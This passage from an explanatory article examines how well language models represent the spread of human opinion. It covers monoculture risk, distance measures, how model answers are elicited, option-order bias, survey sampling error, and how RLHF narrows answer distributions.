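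A better objection, and a correct one, is that the health department should run a survey if it can. A model's estimate is most useful where no survey exists, but nobody can check it there, and a wrong figure stated with confidence could lead the department to send the mobile clinic to the wrong town. This premise therefore supports representing the shares only if the estimates are accurate enough for the decision.

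It also says little about how an assistant should talk to patients, who need the medical evidence whatever their neighbours believe.

### 4. One model can spread one view

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same system. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly rejects a reliable applicant 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will reject the applicant 0.1% of the time. If they share one algorithm, all three will do so 10% of the time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a mathematical model of hiring to show that a more accurate algorithm can leave society worse off once competing firms adopt it.

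Some experimental evidence supports the harm to individuals. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that when decision-makers shared training data, it was reliably more common for the same people to get bad outcomes from all of them. Results were mixed when decision-makers shared a foundation model, a large general model that each of them adapts.

Applying this to opinions also requires assuming that people adopt some of what a chatbot tells them. In a hypothetical population, 60% of people hold view A, 40% hold view B, and each year a random 10% adopt whichever view an assistant gives them. If the assistant always returns the majority view, support for A rises to 64% after one year and about 86% after ten. If it returns A 60% of the time and B 40%, the expected shares don't change. If it returns each view half the time, the expected shares slowly move towards an even split.

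The 10% is made up, and a realistic figure might be far smaller. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites several studies in which help from language models made people's writing and ideas more alike. That is evidence of influence, but people can write more alike without agreeing more about abortion.

Evidence that the models themselves are alike is easier to find, though it is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

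Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question are bound to resemble each other. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but a good part of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They also found that answers can concentrate on one idea, as 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time involved a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who might use river metaphors just as often.

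The choice of baseline can matter even more with multiple-choice tests. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined 72 models on 14,042 questions. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once they accounted for differences in question difficulty. However, their method can mistake shared behaviour for easy questions when the models are too similar, and they couldn't determine which explanation was right. These questions also have correct answers, so agreement on them matters little for pluralism.

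The study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues is more relevant because it includes people. They gave 21 models the same kinds of everyday prompts they had shown 15,000 participants. In English, the models' replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The 41% may exaggerate the gap, because the participants picked from replies that deliberately differed in values, while the models wrote freely. Each participant also saw only 20 of the 60 prompts, so chance makes individual scores more spread out than the models' averages. These two problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

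Even if models are too alike, agreement is still valuable. People who share facts and rules can act together, and two customers who ask the same question may reasonably expect the same answer. Participants in the DeepMind study tended to like the compromise statements, but the system had built those from the participants' own opinions, whereas a chatbot's default answer isn't built from its users' opinions. Matching a population's distribution of answers also wouldn't remove agreement that already exists.

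It may be possible to remedy monoculture without knowing what share of people hold each view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked models to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. The proportion of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, without any estimate of how common traditional values are. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

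### Shares or several views

Real disagreement shows that a single answer will not suit everyone. That alone doesn't justify representing a distribution, because a reply with several views, or a setting that each user controls, would also address the problem. Much of the disagreement in the annotator data is about length and format, which suggests that settings would be the better fix.

The argument for representing the share of people who hold each view rests on the difference between a 52/48 split and a 95/5 split, and on tasks like the vaccination campaign. In both cases, two populations can have the same majority answer and the same list of reasonable views but require different decisions. This supports having a model estimate the shares, whether it states the estimate or a larger system uses it internally. Having an assistant draw its opinion at random is useful mainly in simulation,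 and these cases don't support it.

The risk of monoculture is mostly a reason to show several views. It is a reason to report what share of people hold each view only for someone who wants an assistant to leave the current balance of opinion unchanged, and that aim is doubtful when a popular view is harmful.

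## How to measure whether a model matches a population

A health department that plans around a model's estimates needs to know how far off they are likely to be. Measuring this requires a formula for the distance between two answer distributions, a method for getting the model's distribution, and a survey to compare it with. Whether the model does better than guessing can depend on the choice of formula or method, and the survey has its own errors.

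### Three distance measures

Let p(i) be the share of people who give answer i, and q(i) the model's probability for the same answer. As a formula, total variation distance is:

TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

A distance of 0.2 means that 20% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to produce a perfect match.

Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint, m(i) = (p(i) + q(i)) / 2:

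JS = √( ½ Σ p(i) log(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q(i) log(q(i)/m(i)) )

An answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. Without the square root, the formula gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and JSD can stand for either the distance or the divergence. Both range from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms but have a lower maximum with natural logarithms. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which base they used.

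Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is for options that have an order. It depends on how far probability has to move as well as how much. Number the options 1 to N, and let P(k) and Q(k) be the human and model totals for options 1 to k:

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to N − 1

Take the 50/30/20 split over car-free streets again. The table compares two predictions and an even guess:

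| Prediction | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

The Wasserstein column adds up the gaps between the human and predicted running totals. The human totals are 50% and 80%. The first prediction's totals are 70% and 90%, so its distance is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The second prediction's totals are 70% and 100%, so its distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

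Total variation gives the first two predictions the same score, although 70/30/0 assigns zero probability to an answer that one in five residents chose. Wasserstein distance scores them differently because 70/30/0 moves probability two steps, from keeping access to expanding broadly. Jensen–Shannon distance shows the largest difference between them because it rises sharply when a prediction gives zero probability to an answer that a sizeable share of people chose. The even guess does at least as well as either prediction on all three measures, so a prediction's distance is hard to interpret without the even guess's distance for comparison.

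Some studies use Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), whose value depends on which distribution comes first. If p is the residents' distribution and q is the 70/30/0 prediction, the divergence is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to an answer that some residents give. Swapping the two gives 0.24 with natural logarithms.

Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because survey options usually have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. The team assigned consecutive whole numbers to the options and placed a final option such as "neither" at the average of the others. This numbering makes every step the same size, but the step from "a lower priority"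 to "should not be done" may well be bigger than the step from "a top priority" to "important".

When options have no natural order, as in a list of news sources, Wasserstein distance depends on the order in which they are listed. *Demographic Pluralism* therefore uses Jensen–Shannon distance for every question, then repeats the analysis with Wasserstein distance where the options are ordered. Its conclusions were the same either way, but the choice of distance can change the result. The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled beat the even guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation, but in 20 by Wasserstein distance. The models often missed the exact shares but put the probability on a neighbouring option.

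Papers often convert Wasserstein distance into an alignment score, 1 − W/(N − 1), where a score of 1 is a perfect match. In the streets example, a guess that spreads probability evenly across the answers scores 0.85. Reading that score as "85% right" would greatly overstate how well the guess matches the population.

### Token probabilities, samples and stated percentages

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages on the same questions. They sampled answers by having the model write 30 letters in one reply, such as "ABBBAABD...", with each letter representing one answer.

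The first test gave the model all the information it needed. The prompt gave the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a flip. The probability the model assigned to the token for heads was often far from the figure in the prompt. The share of heads in sequences of 30 flips and the percentages the model stated were both much closer.

They then turned to opinions. They used 100 OpinionQA questions on which American groups often disagree, 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries differ, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books. The prompt named a group, such as Republicans, and in half the conditions also gave that group's real percentages on five other questions. These are the average total variation distances over all datasets, groups and both kinds of prompt:

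| Model | Stated percentages | 30 letters | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

A guess that gave every answer equal probability had a distance of 0.363. Every model did better than this when it stated percentages, but all three models with available token probabilities did worse when the team used those probabilities unadjusted. GPT-4 was nearly the best model in the study when judged by its stated percentages and the worst when judged by its unadjusted token probabilities. Adjusting the temperature removed most of GPT-4's error but hardly any of Llama's.

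The paper also lists a distance of 0.71 for always choosing the most common human answer, which is hard to believe. Under the formula, this distance equals one minus the top answer's share, so the most common answer would have averaged only 29%. On a four-option question, human answers split that evenly would be much closer to the even guess than 0.363. The 0.71 figure may come from a different calculation.

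All five models did worse with 30 letters than with stated percentages, by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Claude Opus. Some of this gap comes from using so few letters. Even when Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the true human distribution, the average distance from that distribution was 0.115. But a model writing 30 letters in a row can adjust later ones to balance earlier ones, which it can't do across separate calls. When Jang and colleagues used a separate call for each simulated person, GPT-4o's distance was about twice as large as when it stated percentages.

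Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to guess the percentages for the American and book questions. The guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 when the models stated percentages. The team didn't find this comparison encouraging, because people are known to predict the opposing party's views poorly and nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about others.

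The information in the prompt also affected the results. In the 30-letter test, the five example questions helped the crowdworkers and every model except GPT-3.5. When given only the group's name, the models overestimated Democrats' interest in reading. Only 13% of simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book, compared with 33% of real ones. Distances measured with real survey results in the prompt can't be compared directly with distances measured without them.

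These models are from 2023 and 2024, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models do better on behavioural science tasks when they state percentages than when they are sampled. It also found that models that are good at one method tend to be good at the other. This is compatible with Jang and colleagues' finding of almost no relation between the two methods' errors, because they compared questions put to one model, while *BehaviorBench* compared models. The main exceptions in *BehaviorBench* were models built to predict human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating percentages.

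*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three open models with World Values Survey results from 66 countries and regions. The models' stated percentages had alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, and their token probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. The advantage came from the spread of answers, since the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to people's top answers. On a scale where 0 is a single answer and 1 is an even split, people averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and token probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51.

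The two methods also disagreed on the most likely answer for 37% of questions, so a good score for stated percentages doesn't show how the model will answer when a user asks it directly.

### Option order and wording

A model's choice can depend on the letter beside an option. In their census experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the answers in many orders but always labelled them A, B, C and so on. Averaged over all the orders, a model that responded only to content would choose each letter equally often. Every model departed substantially from this, usually by choosing A too often, and the bias was strongest in small models. Instruction training didn't remove it. Reversing the options for sex could change whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

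The usual correction is to average the model's answers over the different orders of the options. A hypothetical model that puts 80% on option A, whatever it contains, answers "yes" 80% of the time when "yes" is first and 20% of the time when "no" is first, for an average of 50%. Averaging removes the letter bias, but the 50% isn't evidence of a divided opinion. This is roughly what happened with the base models in the census experiment. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of 25 questions.

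This affects claims about whose opinions a model reflects. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic, and that models poorly matched people who were over 65 or widowed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and the poorly matched groups had the least. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found that the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1 32B matched Mongolia better than all but one of the 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia's answers were also spread almost evenly. Comparing each group's answers with an even split across the answer options would catch cases like these.

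Newer models are still sensitive to the order of answer options. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reversed the options in World Values Survey questions, which changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 22.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Training on survey data doesn't eliminate the problem. In a pilot for *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), reversing the labels shifted the predictions of two fine-tuned systems by Jensen–Shannon values of 0.112 and 0.123.

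The direction of the bias also varies, so a correction fitted to one model may make another worse. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models favoured options near the end of the list. *GYROval* (2026) reports that telling a model the order of the options is random, or having it reason first, doesn't help enough. For hosted models that return only text, it concludes that changing the order across trials is the only workable remedy.

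But shuffling the options won't make the answers accurate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used GPT-6-sol to simulate respondents choosing from the original options in surveys on the environment and low birth rates. Across seven questions, the simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 31 points with the options in their original order and 33 points with them shuffled. On one housing question, 98.8% of simulated respondents put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people.

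Wording affects people's answers too, so a model whose answers never changed with wording would also be inaccurate. For instance, when a survey drops the middle option from a scale, people who would have chosen it should move to weak agreement or disagreement. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models on changes like this and on changes that shouldn't affect the answers. No model followed the human pattern on every type of change, and every model's answers shifted after changes that don't affect people's answers.

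Question order can also affect the results. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had more than 1,100 simulated Koreans, run on Gemini, answer 36 questions in the survey's order and then in random orders. Random order raised average ratings on the five-point questions by 0.05 to 0.30 points. For some questions, the effect of order was as large as the study's main measure of error.

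### Reversed groups and missing answers

A model can match the distribution of a whole population while making large errors about the groups within it. When a model swaps the shares of two equal groups, as in the earlier example with 80% and 20%, its total variation distance is 0.60 for each group but 0 for the population. If a model's overall prediction is the size-weighted average of its group predictions, the overall distance is never larger than the weighted average of the group distances. Checking the groups is therefore the stricter test, although matching each group's distribution is not the same as matching the difference between groups.

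The group distances can be combined in more than one way. If a model's distance is 0.05 for 95% of a population and 0.60 for the remaining 5%, weighting the two groups by size gives 0.08, weighting them equally gives 0.33, and taking the worst group gives 0.60. Wu and Bodhwani don't prefer one method in general, because the right choice depends on the claim. A forecast of a national vote can reasonably weight by size, while a claim that a model works for everyone should include the worst group's distance.

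Rare answers also need a separate check, because leaving one out adds little to the distance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting whether a model keeps some probability on uncommon answers that people do give. One simple measure would be the share of people whose answer the model gives less than 1% of the time. In the streets example, this share is zero for the 70/20/10 prediction and 20% for 70/30/0.

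Rare answers are hard to check by sampling. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will be missing from 21% of sets of 30 samples (0.95³⁰), and one that it gives 1% of the time will be missing from 37% of sets of 100. A researcher therefore needs many samples before concluding that the model never gives an answer.

### Sampling error in the human figures

Even a perfect model won't have a measured distance of zero, because the human shares are estimates. With n randomly chosen respondents and a true share p, the expected absolute error in the estimated share is about

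√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

For 100 respondents from a population split 50/50, this is 0.04. On a question with two options, total variation distance equals the error in either share, so a model that gives the true 50/50 split will appear to be 4 points off on average. More options raise the figure:

| Respondents | Two equally common options | Four equally common options |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
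| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The value for 30 respondents and four options is close to the 0.115 that Meister and colleagues measured with 30 draws. When a researcher also samples the model's answers, both samples add error. If 100 people's answers and 100 model answers are drawn from the same 50/50 distribution, the expected distance between the two samples is nearly 6 points.

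Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error. A distance can't be negative, so the survey's overestimates and underestimates both add to the average instead of canceling out. Subtracting 4 points from every result would overcorrect for models that are far off. If a model gives 60% when the truth is 50%, surveys of 100 people will show an average distance of 10.1 points, barely above the true 10. The noise matters most for models that are nearly right, and for comparisons between good models.

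Dividing the respondents at random into two halves and measuring the distance between the halves shows how much two samples from the same population differ, although each half is noisier than the full survey. For a weighted survey, the n in the formula should be the effective number of respondents. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a precise-looking figure for a small group may be mostly noise.

Some errors in the comparison don't shrink with more respondents. Translation can change what a question means between countries. Opinions also change over time. The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, while the models' training text ran to 2024 or 2025. They note that nobody can tell whether such models reproduce the opinions of one period or a blend of several. A model could miss the 2019 figures partly because it reflects more recent opinions.

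### What to report

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for papers in this area. A paper should identify the kind of pluralism it claims, the reference population and how the survey sampled it. It should explain how the researchers collected the human judgments and the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim. It should report sample sizes and margins of error for group results. It should also give the prompt format, option order, temperature and number of samples where they affect the result. Jo lowered a small model's average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17 just by choosing a better temperature.

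The statement "this model is 86% aligned with Americans" is less useful than a detailed report, such as the following one with invented figures. A model stated the percentage of American adults who would choose each option on 60 four-option questions, which 2,500 adults had answered in May 2026. The average total variation distance between the model's percentages and the respondents' was 0.14, compared with 0.27 for giving every option the same percentage and 0.03 between random halves of the respondents. Of eight groups, the model matched the 240 people over 75 least well, with a distance of 0.21. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's percentages by 0.02 on average, and 1% of respondents gave answers that the model had assigned almost no probability.

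Whether 0.14 is good enough depends on the decision, and Meister and colleagues deliberately set no threshold. In the earlier vaccination example, where one town needs a mobile clinic and the other needs nurses, the total variation distance between the towns' answer distributions is 0.20. An estimate halfway between them is 0.10 from each. A model with an average distance of 0.14 could therefore produce the same estimate for both towns, and the health department couldn't tell which one needs the clinic.

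## How alignment training narrows the spread of answers

After alignment training, language models usually give a narrower range of answers than base models or people do. This is partly because of the mathematics of RLHF. Even if 60% of raters prefer one answer, 40% prefer another, and the reward model captures that split perfectly, training can produce a model that gives the more popular answer 99% of the time.

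### From a 60/40 split to 99%

RLHF looks for a model that earns high scores from the reward model without moving too far from the model it started as. Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) the starting model's probability, and r(y) the answer's score. The usual objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting model, which is zero if training has changed nothing. Developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

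At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The quantity r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this solution is unique and that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. RLHF in this form never removes an answer completely, but it can make one very rare.

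With only two answers, A and B, Z cancels out:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

When 60% of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model puts the two scores ln 1.5 apart, so the last factor equals 1.5 to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model also gives A 60% of the time and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The final odds are about 86 to 1, so the model gives A 98.9% of the time. Other starting points and values of β give these final shares for A:

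| Starting share of A | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 98.9% |

Two cells match the raters' 60% exactly, but only because the starting share and β happen to fit together. With β at 0.1, the starting model would have to give A 2.5% of the time to match. A very large β also keeps a 60/40 model near 60/40, but then the raters hardly influence it.

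*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward. Without a penalty, the best strategy is always to give the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. A penalty weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

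Real training may stop well short of the optimum, so 98.9% isn't a forecast for any particular model. The 60% describes raters' choices between two replies, and a rater may prefer a well-written defence of a view they reject. So even a model that matched the raters' choices perfectly could misrepresent the population's opinions.

### Which answer gains when raters disagree

With three or more answers, training may not favour the one that most raters like best. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by the share of voters who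 prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

Imagine that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although 60% of raters put A first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model gives B about 95% of the time. The raters who put A first could prevent this by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

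Pairwise choices also don't record how much each person cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. If 80% of users prefer a reply without the grant, the scores of the two replies differ by ln 4. If the chatbot initially mentions the grant in half its replies and β is 0.1, the optimally trained chatbot mentions it in about one reply in a million. Some low-income students then never learn how they could afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience.

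Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average benefit from such comparisons alone. But they don't recommend simply giving more weight to strong feelings, because catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also showed an effect of pooling in real data, using ratings from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness ratings and 25.1% for the one trained on both. This is good evidence that pooling blends different standards into one score. But the standards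 came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values, and the team tested reward models, not finished chatbots.

### Other causes of narrowing

Annotators' preferences can make a model's likely answers even more likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews evidence that annotators tend to favour replies that were already likely under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds α ln π_ref(y) to an answer's score, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. By itself, the added term raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β before rescaling. If α equals β, it squares the probabilities, as halving the temperature does.

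Raters also can't express a preference for a reply they never see. Models usually write the replies that raters compare, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that few ordinary sets of replies include one that leans towards traditional values. They then tried to teach models to favour traditional or secular values, and to put either self-expression or economic and physical security first. All four training and prompting methods they tested struggled with ordinary sets, including those in PRISM, which come from 21 models, but did much better with sets in which one model had deliberately written replies with different values. Information about people's disagreement can therefore be partly missing before anyone fits a reward model. The team used deliberately varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries.

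Training stages other than RLHF also narrow answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked two model versions, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DPO learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, but its optimum has the same form as the RLHF formula. Instruct lost most of its diversity during DPO, as we would expect from the formula, but Think had already lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then made Think's answers more varied on most tasks. The tasks included coding, summarising and story writing, so opinions might follow a different pattern.

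Some narrowing may come from trying to predict individuals. If 60% of a group would answer "yes", guessing "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time. Guessing "yes" for a random 60% reproduces the group's split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional predictors trained on survey data also gave too narrow a spread of answers. Language models gave a more realistic spread but were less accurate about individuals.

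The same study edited two models to remove their safety behaviour. The ratio of variance in the model's answers to variance in people's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss 120B, but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3. Safety training seems to have narrowed the spread of gpt-oss 120B's answers and widened that of Gemma 3's.

### Early survey evidence

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' survey answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers matched those of political moderates less closely than the base model davinci's did, scoring 0.705 compared with 0.792 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It also scored lower than davinci for conservatives and liberals.

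The model's answers seemed to converge on the most common views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only the top answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers left out the disagreement among them.

AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models, scoring 0.804 for moderates against 0.810 for j1-grande. This could mean some kinds of tuning do little harm. But Santurkar and colleagues relied on limited public information from the companies, and j1-grande may itself have had some instruction training.

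Durmus and colleagues found that one Anthropic model's answers most resembled those from the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it.

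Prompting the model to answer as someone from Russia could replace one narrow distribution with another. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model's probability of answering "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians gave that answer. The model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, while 42.1% of Russians chose it.

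The study had no base model for comparison, so it can't show that alignment training caused the narrowness. Durmus and colleagues did vary the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

Sorensen and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison in 2024. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models and people on GlobalOpinionQA and on a 120-question personality test, averaging over five prompts. These are some of the results, with the base model first and the aligned version second:

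| Model | United States | Japan | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA / Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Counting the results for Germany and a second tuned version of LLaMA, the aligned model's answers were further from people's than the pre-alignment model's were in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about all the GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm that the "before" model was the base version of the "after" model.

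The base models weren't good matches either. The distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26, so American survey results would probably have predicted Japanese opinion better than any of these models did.

Some of the base models' advantage may also come from spreading probability evenly across answers. The 32-billion-parameter base model that Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled did no better than a guess that gives every answer equal probability, and its aligned version did worse. Alignment training may therefore have replaced a vague guess with a confident one that was often wrong, rather than distorting an accurate picture of public opinion.

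### Tests of newer models

More recent open models show the same pattern. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets. The figures below are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are squared distances and therefore look smaller than those in the previous table:

| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
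|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Personality test | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Interest in books | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

The instruction-tuned model was worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn task, which doesn't involve human opinion. Llama also lost less than the other two models on GlobalOpinionQA, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

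Tuning also made models less responsive to evidence about a particular person or task. When the prompt contained examples, such as someone's earlier survey answers, the tuned models predicted the next answer significantly less accurately in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurately in seven. They did not generally lose accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests that also included examples. Tuning raised Gemma's calibration error on individual World Values Survey answers from 0.015 to 0.223.

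But base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, and the divergences above exclude the rest. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also had each model write 100 answers to tasks with many correct solutions. Given only a description of the task, the base models averaged 5.8 different valid answers and the tuned models 11.7. Given three examples instead, the base models averaged 37.2 and the tuned models 21.5. A base model's variety is therefore most useful to someone who can supply examples or discard bad output.

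Companies often don't release the base versions of their commercial models, so outside researchers can't repeat the before-and-after test on most of the strongest ones. They can still compare the finished models with people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had people and recent models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Kimi K2, judge how likely various conclusions were. People's judgments varied more than Gemini 3's on every item. Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because models often began producing endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's.

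These were judgments of likelihood, but GPT-6-sol's answers were similarly narrow on a matter of opinion. In the housing question discussed earlier, nearly all its simulated respondents put the same policy among their top two choices.

A model's answers can vary little even when it answers as a particular person. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 OpinionQA questions as each of five described people, repeating each combination of question and person 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer every time. One real person might be that consistent, but the same consistency is an error when a short description stands for thousands of people who would disagree with each other.

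Narrowing isn't inevitable, however. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same prompt match. In the car-free streets example, two random residents agree 38% of the time, so two answers from a model with twice the human rate would match 76% of the time. On three large social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models had typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On programming problems, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human rate, so some gave more varied solutions than people did. Further training on people's answers brought the rates close to the human level on all three surveys.

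### Open-ended answers

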